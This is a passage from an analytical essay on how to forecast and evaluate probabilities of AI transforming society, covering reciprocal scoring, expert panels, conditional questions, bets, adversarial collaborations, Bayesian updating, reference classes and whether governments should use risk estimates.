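Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two separate teams, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

To explain why this might produce honest work, they imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, so they could all be lazy and still win. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and everyone believes that serious work leads to the same figure, only 500 million can win.

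Careful people could plausibly reach the same figure for next month's oil price, but this is much less plausible for machine intelligence, where their forecasts differ by decades.

Forecasters might also leave out something they know if they think the other team doesn't know it. Karger and his co-authors reply that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person who finds it will not move the median of 50 people without telling the team and convincing most of it, so the method works best for evidence that is easy to share and hard to dispute.

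In June 2021, 1,284 people took part in a test of the method. They answered ten questions about the last day of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lot. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On another measure, which also took account of the ranges people gave, the first group did slightly better than the second.

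This is good evidence that the method makes people try. It is weaker evidence about distant events, because the questions closed within four weeks and the superforecasters were more accurate than everyone else, so people who tried to match the panel's forecasts were aiming for answers close to the truth.

A second study showed that agreement between panels does not guarantee accurate forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September that year.

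The same could happen with AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. When it did, someone who had forecast 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters. Under reciprocal scoring, that person would have lost money for disagreeing with them.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that reciprocal scores identify skilled forecasters almost as well as scores based on results do, which makes reciprocal scoring useful for choosing whom to ask. But researchers needed questions with known results to establish this, so the finding doesn't show whether the same people have any skill at questions about 2100.

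### Asking a panel for the verdict

Another approach is to let a panel decide whether the event has happened. The monthly expert survey LEAP does this for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

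The median expert gave an 80% probability. Supposing that it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. It would be easy to misquote the experts as giving even odds by 2050. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so they would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. (The products are rough, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.)

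A panel can judge evidence that the question's writers didn't foresee, but it can also change its standards. Panellists could already have different standards in mind, because a footnote to the same survey describes the target as beating "the top human performance", which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. LEAP's organisers planned it as a three-year project, so somebody will have to keep recruiting members for it to deliver a verdict in 2070.

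LEAP also asks how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is the rise of humans. Deciding which level AI has reached depends on judgement, because no instrument can measure it.

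| | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Chance of level 9 or 10, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 35% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | About 32% |

The mean forecasts of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times rose only slightly, partly because 15% of participants raised their forecast, and 11% lowered it, by more than a level.

Revisions like these offer a limited test of the forecasts before 2040. If forecasters already account properly for the evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. A single rise proves little, but if the mean rose in several survey waves in a row, readers could conclude that the earlier forecasts had been too low.

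The LEAP question about rapid progress by 2030 has a more basic problem. The institute first published the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, but a critic pointed out in November 2025 that panellists had predicted a share of votes. The two can differ, since a candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

To see how far the two can differ, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it does not, she expects 15% to say so anyway. The average share she expects is

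0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

If she gives the most likely share instead, her answer is 15%. The same belief can therefore produce 15%, 20% or 30%, depending on how she reads the question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the result, but nobody can now tell how each panellist understood the question. A survey can avoid this ambiguity by asking separately for each person's own probability and for the vote they expect in each case.

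### "If AI reaches X, what happens to Y?"

Two people may give the same probability of transformation for opposite reasons. Suppose X is some level of AI ability, and nobody expects a transformation without it.

| | Chance that AI reaches X | Chance of transformation if it does | Overall chance of transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Jon | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Kit | 12% | 50% | 6% |

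Jon and Kit appear to agree, but if AI reached X, Kit's probability would rise to 50% and Jon's only to 10%. Conditional questions reveal this difference years before anyone can settle the main question.

In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR put such questions to eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. It asked whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018, which would be a tripling in speed. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both extra computing power and better methods.

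The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they had to suppose that by 2027 AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts said 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Most of the original gap therefore came from doubts about whether AI would reach that level. The experts' figure hardly changed, which is odd unless they already expected AI to get there, but there were only eight experts, so this may be due to chance.

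The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when asked to suppose that progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, but the gap did not close. Their written reasons suggest that they disagreed partly because they were imagining different scenarios. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided about this.

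Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same approach with 69 economists and several other groups. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Even assuming this scenario, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. AI specialists forecast 5.3%. No group's median was close to the 30% that some economists have discussed.

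The researchers then divided up the spread in the economists' forecasts of growth for 2030.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences that each economist expects between scenarios | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

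They concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable it will become. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that the dispute is about AI, not economics.

The 0.3% figure is tiny partly because these economists expect even very capable AI to change growth so little. If an economist expects rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, raising her probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20% changes her overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If she expected it to add 28 points, the same increase in probability would change her forecast by more than three and a half points. Disagreement about capability would therefore matter far more among people who expect explosive growth.

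The scenarios also combined mental work with robotics, so two economists could both accept "rapid progress" and picture different machines. The calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counted any disagreement about those two as disagreement about effects. Economists' median forecasts for the two differed by only 0.6 points of growth, so the merging probably explains at most a small part of the 16.1%.

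Conditional forecasts are easy to mistake for claims about causes. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors give the example of a rule requiring masks. Governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster might expect more deaths if there is a rule, even while believing that it saves lives. Someone might also give a high chance of catastrophe "if governments restrict AI" because governments would probably act only after something alarming. To ask about the policy's effect, the organiser must tell forecasters to suppose that it starts immediately and everything else stays the same. Nobody can observe that hypothetical situation, so these answers again need something like reciprocal scoring.

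### Betting on the end of the world

Nobody could collect on an ordinary bet on human extinction, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Financially, this is a loan that the borrower need not repay if everyone is dead. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. If r is the real rate at which someone could otherwise borrow or invest, the bet breaks even for them when the probability of catastrophe is

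p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Real interest rate available elsewhere | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

The bet is worthwhile to Yudkowsky if he thinks a catastrophe is more likely than the break-even probability at his interest rate, and to Caplan if he thinks it is less likely than the break-even probability at his own. Someone who could otherwise borrow only at 10% would benefit from taking Yudkowsky's side even if they saw no danger at all. An observer therefore has to know what interest rates were available to each party before treating the bet as evidence of their beliefs. Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. If Caplan could earn 2% elsewhere and saw a 10% chance of default, his break-even probability would fall from 35% to 28%.

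Bets like this are too imprecise to measure small probabilities. At a real rate of 2%, a fair repayment on $100 after 13 years is about $131 if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and $136 if it is 5%. The difference is about a third of a percentage point of interest a year, and few people know their borrowing costs over 13 years that precisely.

The believer gains only by spending the money before the predicted catastrophe. People who expect a boom may also like these terms, since they could easily repay $200 if they became very rich. To distinguish the two beliefs, the contract has to specify what happens if AI transforms the world and everyone survives.

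### Opponents looking for a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would show who is right. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, tries this with the *AI 2027* scenario and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two sides agreed on one clear test. If companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within ten years, the view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful. Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do so faster and more cheaply.

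Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself without human help. On the other side, *AI 2027* rated strong AGI more likely than not within the decade, so if it has not appeared by late 2035, that will count against its forecast.

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but to their surprise found none. Both expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so high scores would not favour either view. Both also thought that in 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. They disagreed about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. They promised to develop measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner, but the essay gave none.

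Opponents can also make the same mistake. All of them expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after they made this forecast, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Someone could object that mathematics is not science, but the forecast already looks too cautious.

Narayanan reportedly offered an earlier test. A comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* says he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and whether the test is met depends on how many errors the assistant can make and still count as working.

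A larger attempt had similar trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

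Some forecasters who disagree have since found a question that will be settled sooner. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil differed mainly over whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. If it does not happen, Erdil's Brier score will be about 0.04 and Kokotajlo's at least 0.25. If it does, Erdil's will be about 0.64 and Kokotajlo's below 0.25. One result is weak evidence of whose judgement is better, but they will have it in just over two years if they agree on how to recognise such an AI.

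### Machines as forecasters

Skilled forecasters are scarce and their time is expensive, so AI systems could make all these methods cheaper. On short-range questions, AI systems are already nearly as accurate as the best people. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test, and the best AI model had 0.101. Those scores are roughly equivalent to missing every question by 28 and 32 percentage points, respectively. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap around the end of 2026.

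Developers can train these systems on thousands of questions drawn from the news, because the answers arrive within weeks or months. Training adjusts a system by comparing its forecasts with the results. Questions about 2060 have no results yet. A system trained on short-term questions also learns from a period when most things changed little. That period is a sensible guide to next month but may be a poor guide to a possible break with the past.

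Reciprocal scoring would not solve this, because AI systems have learned from much of the same writing. Two systems may agree for that reason alone, and both may repeat mistakes in that writing.

Consistency is much easier to check when the forecaster is an AI system, because an evaluator can ask it thousands of related questions in an afternoon. Its probability of transformation by 2050 must be at least as high as its probability by 2040. If it gives a 40% chance that AI reaches some level of ability, and a 50% chance of transformation if that happens, it cannot give transformation an overall chance of 10%, because those two answers imply at least 20%. The evaluator can find such errors without waiting for any outcome. But consistency doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, since a system could consistently give transformation a 1% chance or a 90% chance.

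## From evidence to a probability

To choose between a 1% chance of transformation and a 90% chance, an evaluator needs a prior, meaning a starting probability, and a rule for changing it as evidence arrives. The standard rule is Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Two people who agree about the ratio can still reach very different probabilities because they held very different ones before considering the evidence.

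### How extraordinary is the claim?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues for assigning a low prior probability to a strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines become smarter at an accelerating rate until they exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Showing that such growth is possible, or that nothing rules it out, is not enough.

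He compares growth rates to show how much the claim requires. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In a model by Nick Bostrom, it takes less than 18 months. Research usually becomes harder as it goes on. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers kept Moore's law going only by adding huge numbers of researchers and huge sums of money.

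A comment on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, offers two replies. The first is that progress can speed up even as ideas become harder to find, if the supply of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of ability takes twice as much research as the one before, but also makes four times as much research possible per year. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. The reasoning is correct, but nobody knows whether the supply would grow that fast. The second reply is that world output has grown hyperbolically for thousands of years, so a forecast that this will continue is not extraordinary. This reply is weaker because the ancient figures are too poor to establish that growth was hyperbolic.

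Thorstad's argument also addresses only an intelligence explosion, which is a narrower claim than transformation. He sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. Machines no cleverer than people might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did if they were cheap and numerous. The transformation claim therefore deserves a higher prior than an intelligence explosion.

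In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggests that people who find such forecasts too wild to believe usually have a simple comparison in mind. A founder who expects to build the next Google is probably wrong, because almost none of the many startups becomes Google. A similar comparison makes it look very unlikely that the present century is the most important. If humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

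Karnofsky answers that this is plainly not a typical century, since the world economy has grown more in the last two than in all earlier history. He also counts something else, which is how long people have been trying to build such machines. The simplest method is Laplace's rule. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens within the next m at

m / (n + m + 1)

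AI research began in 1956, so by 2021 it had failed to produce AGI for 65 years. The rule gives 15/81, or about 19%, for the fifteen years to 2036. This is too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year. A more careful report, from the organisation Karnofsky helped to run, put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, using almost no information about how AI works. Karnofsky's figures for a similar kind of AI were more than 10%, about 50% and about two thirds for the same three dates.

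He concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. To reach 50%, someone who starts at 13% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7, while someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of about 1,000.

He also distrusts very general grounds for doubt, because they would mislead the people who really did live in the most important century. But any base rate will mislead people who are exceptions to it. A woman whose lottery ticket has one chance in ten million should expect to lose, and if she wins, she can find out by checking the numbers. Evidence that strong can overcome a low prior. The prior matters in this debate because neither side has evidence nearly as strong.

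### Choosing a reference class

Thorstad and Karnofsky disagree partly about which reference class, or set of past cases, should supply the prior. The table shows how much the prior depends on this choice. The counts in the first two rows are invented for illustration. The other two rows are based on David Roodman's figures for world output since 10,000 BCE and on the assumption that growth has jumped only once since then, around the Industrial Revolution.

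| What the evaluator counts | Result of the count | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies that the familiar world was about to end or be remade | 200 prophecies, none fulfilled | 0.5% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy | 20 technologies, one of which changed society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 9% |
| Jumps in growth, per year | One in 12,000 years, with 19 years left until 2045 | 0.16% |
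| Jumps in growth, per doubling of world output | One in 15.5 doublings, with about one more due by 2045 | 6% |

(The first two rows add one to the successes and two to the cases, as Laplace's rule does for a single further trial.)

The last two rows use the same history, but one answer is about forty times the other. Counting by years assumes that a jump was as likely in a decade of the Stone Age as in a decade of modern industry. Counting by doublings assumes that economic growth brings the next jump closer. The second assumption seems more reasonable, but a single jump can't confirm it, and neither row distinguishes a jump caused by machines from any other.

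Doubters who compare the transformation claim with failed prophecies are using a reference class that, by definition, contains no successes. A fair class would include forecasts of great change that came true, such as physicists' warnings in the 1930s about atomic bombs, and would separate forecasts that gave a mechanism from those that relied on scripture. The class of general-purpose technologies has a different weakness. It assumes that AI is a tool that people use, as they use electricity, which believers in the transformation claim deny.

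Recent data on AI have the same problem. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. But that trend line would describe today's systems, and the people concerned about extinction are worried about later ones.

Fisher and Severini compared the arguments of believers and doubters and found that they disagree more about the history of technology than about the machines. Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, have used much of the same data, but Kurzweil sees exponential growth while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in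 the United States it is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that believers have a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that machines can be intelligent, that the distant past is a guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. That is too much to require of a moderate believer, who needs growth only to last long enough and can assign a probability to each point instead of proving it. The finding about history also comes from reading prominent writers, not from a survey. It does fit the recent study of economists, who disagreed much more about the effect of capable AI on growth than about how capable AI would become.

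An evaluator can average several classes instead of picking one. The four in the table average 4%, but that figure depends on which classes the table includes. It is more honest to repeat the calculation with more than one prior and check whether the conclusion changes.

### A worked update

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The claim is that machine intelligence will transform society by 2045, and the prior is 10%, slightly above the highest figure in the table.

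Economic data have shown no decisive sign of a transformation, but AI has produced mathematical results far ahead of forecasts.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm economic data | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Mathematical results far ahead of forecasts | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |

For the economic data, multiply each starting probability by the probability of the evidence. This gives 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 for the claim and 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 against it. The new probability is the claim's share of the total:

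0.090 / (0.090 + 0.882) = 9.3%

The lack of unusual change in the data hardly alters the probability of a transformation by 2045, because it was likely whether or not one is coming. Most paths to a transformation by then would still look ordinary in 2026.

The mathematical results come next, starting from 9.3%:

(0.093 × 0.5) / (0.093 × 0.5 + 0.907 × 0.1) = 34%

Together the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by about 4.6. Someone who started at 0.5% would rise to only about 2%, and someone who started at 50% would rise to 82%, so people who started far apart would still disagree widely.

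### How to dispute the likelihoods

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence, calm data and great theorems, are independent once you know whether the claim is true. That may be wrong. If AI is very good at proofs and little use for anything else, the two would tend to occur together. In this example the assumption makes little difference, because calm data are so probable whether or not the claim is true. With the four likelihoods unchanged, even the strongest possible dependence would leave the answer between 31% and 41%.

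The assumption causes a much larger error if an evaluator counts each mathematical result separately. Suppose the unit distance problem, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis each get a ratio of 5. Multiplying all three ratios, instead of using only one, would raise the probability from 34% to 93%. But the same general advance in AI led to all three results, so after the first, the others were much less surprising, whether or not society is about to change.

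A doubter could also reject the figure of 0.10. Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to practise, so great theorems might be fairly likely even in a world where AI transforms little else. Raising 0.10 to 0.30 lowers the final probability to about 15%. A believer might reply that AI has also exceeded forecasts of revenue and computer security, and use 0.80 and 0.05 instead, which gives 62%. They agree about what has happened but disagree about what an ordinary future would have looked like by now, which no observation can settle directly.

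Forecasters can at least make it harder to choose convenient numbers by writing down the likelihoods before the results arrive. The prior also has to predate the evidence. Someone who first settled on 10% in December 2026 already knew the result on the Riemann hypothesis, so updating on it would count it twice.

### The possibility nobody has listed

The claim is either true or false, but to estimate how probable the evidence would be if it were false, an evaluator has to imagine what would happen instead. The figures of 0.98 and 0.10 come from imagining a fairly ordinary future, and the calculation leaves out any future that nobody has thought of.

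The usual remedy is to set aside some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, the possibility that the truth is something nobody has put on the list. Suppose it gets 20%, and the other 80% keeps its old proportions. That leaves 8% for transformation as people now describe it and 72% for the ordinary future as people now describe it. Call the probability of the evidence under the catch-all L. The probability of the described transformation is then

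0.036 / (0.036 + 0.071 + 0.2 × L)

where 0.036 is 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.50 and 0.071 is 0.72 × 0.98 × 0.10.

Nobody can work out L, because nobody knows what the catch-all contains. The answer is 34% if L is 0, as before, and 12% if L is 1. The 12% figure is extreme, because it requires the evidence to be certain under futures nobody has imagined. If the evidence is only as likely under those futures as under the described transformation, the answer is 18%. More evidence won't necessarily narrow the range, because each new piece has its own unknown probability under the catch-all.

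Some of the unlisted futures might also transform society, in ways nobody has described. If all of them did, the chance of some kind of transformation could be as high as 77%. Doubters therefore can't assume that the catch-all's probability belongs to futures without a transformation.

The philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason to take seriously the possibilities no one has thought of. Scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they knew when one that none of them had yet thought of fitted their evidence at least as well. Nineteenth-century astronomers, for example, could not compare Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and argues that scientists today are probably in a similar position. Forecasters of machine intelligence have much less evidence than those astronomers had, so they have more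 reason to expect that they have missed some possibilities.

Philosophers of decision-making now study this predicament as "limited awareness", the subject of Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, coal was a possible alternative. The builders chose well, but they did not know about climate change, which was one of the best reasons for their choice. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering every other way the world might be makes sense, because a person would have to grasp the full set of possibilities to know what was left over. They accept a more modest catch-all for people who realise that their list may be incomplete, which stands for whatever those people think they might have left out.

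They also argue that people can learn when they tend to overlook things. An evaluator could therefore replace the arbitrary 20% with a figure based on past forecasts, for example by collecting forecasts from the 1990s and counting how many allowed for machines that learn by predicting text. If this record supported reserving 50%, the range in the example would widen to 4–34%.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) warns that such records may mislead because people do not discover possibilities at random. They notice what interests them and what their friends discuss. For example, a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds might realise that public sympathy for AI could help a hostile system take over. The campaigner should then suspect that there are other undiscovered drawbacks, but has no good way to estimate how many. DiGiovanni concludes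 that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, cannot say which of their options is best.

A common objection is that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers that not knowing which is larger is different from knowing that they are equal. This is convincing, but DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns the total value of everything that will ever happen. Whether one defined event occurs by 2045 is a much narrower question. In the example, ignorance widened the probability range for the described transformation, but the range still excludes both 1% and 90%.

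A single probability also doesn't show how much of it reflects ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and that one has a star and two are blank. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But without that assumption, you know only that it is between one in six and four in six. Lohn calls the lower bound Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the upper bound Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

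The distinction between ignorance and evidence against an outcome matters when someone combines forecasts. Suppose two independent experts put a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the rest of each expert's 100% is evidence that no catastrophe will happen, their combined figure is about 4%, because each expert's evidence against a catastrophe reinforces the other's. If the rest is only ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. Readers of a survey that collects only one number from each expert cannot tell which case applies. Lohn therefore suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against, though he admits that the answers will still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

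### Vivid stories and long chains

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the shorter story comes true whenever the longer one does. People often judge the longer story more probable anyway, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason, apparently because the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

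A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* invites the same mistake. If a story has fifteen independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is only 21%. A reader who finds the story convincing has learned that one route is coherent, but not that it is likely. Doubters can tell vivid stories too, in which investors panic, data centres close and AI companies fail as many dot-com companies did. People make the reverse mistake when they treat one wrong detail as a refutation. China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, but the claim that AI will bring radical change does not depend on that merger.

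People who are wary of stories often break a claim into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, used a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. A figure that small is easy to reach, since six steps at 50% each also give about 1.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of steps is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is the kind of technology for which each of six steps is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is the kind for which each is 10% likely. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those chances gives 1.6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, or 27%. If the first step happens,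 that is strong evidence that AI is the first kind, so the later steps become much more likely.

Chains also leave out alternative routes. If a machine could cause a catastrophe without step three, multiplying by the probability of step three makes the answer too low. Caution adds to the error, because someone who lowers the probability of each of eight steps from 90% to 70% to be safe cuts the product from 43% to 6%.

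Bates emphasises that the uncertainty in such estimates spans several orders of magnitude, and argues that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Even if that is true, the overall risk can be higher than 3%. For example, if there were a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk would very probably be below 3%, but the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 5%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally need the overall chance.

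Lohn reports from a study of worried and sceptical forecasters that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful. Both groups can test their habits by also building a chain of steps to the opposite conclusion. An ordinary 2045 also requires many things to happen: progress has to slow, no rival company or country can find a way round the obstacle, and any machines that do match people have to change little. If someone's chains give 2% for transformation and 5% for an ordinary future, the remaining 93% belongs to routes that both chains left out.

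### Should governments use the number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, though they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and an unsupported estimate does not provide one. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate.

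- *Past cases.* An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened, and neither extinct animals nor the Industrial Revolution show whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- *Theory.* Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
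- *Judgement.* Without cases or a theory, the forecaster is guessing. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

A good record on other questions does not help much, they say, because it can't show whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. On their assumptions, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better.

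That figure is misleading because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that very few questions concern rare events. If both answered 300 independent questions about one-in-a-million events, the second forecaster, who gives each event a 1% chance, would expect about three to happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be 5%, so the exaggeration would soon become clear. But this would show only that the forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events of that kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the same might not be true of the forecaster's probabilities for AI.

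Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Precise figures do not ensure clear communication either. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

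Their argument is weaker against the transformation claim than against estimates of extinction. Society has been transformed before, so there are at least a few cases to count. Probabilities between 10% and 40% are also much easier to check than tiny ones. A forecaster who says 30% for events that happen 20% of the time will probably have a worse score than an accurate rival within a couple of hundred questions. However, skill on short-term questions may still not carry over to long-term ones.

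The main reply is that a decision still depends on a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, since 0.5 × 0.2% × $10 trillion = $10 billion. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, but if it never states a number, nobody can question its estimate or compare it with a track record. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have no basis for being confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

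This reply is strong but can be taken too far. A government's decision shows at most whether its unstated probability is above or below a threshold. It doesn't show even that if the government had other reasons, such as doubts about whether the safeguard would work or whether it had the right to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and a government can adopt those without estimating the risk. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a principle about legitimate government that a better probability estimate would not refute.

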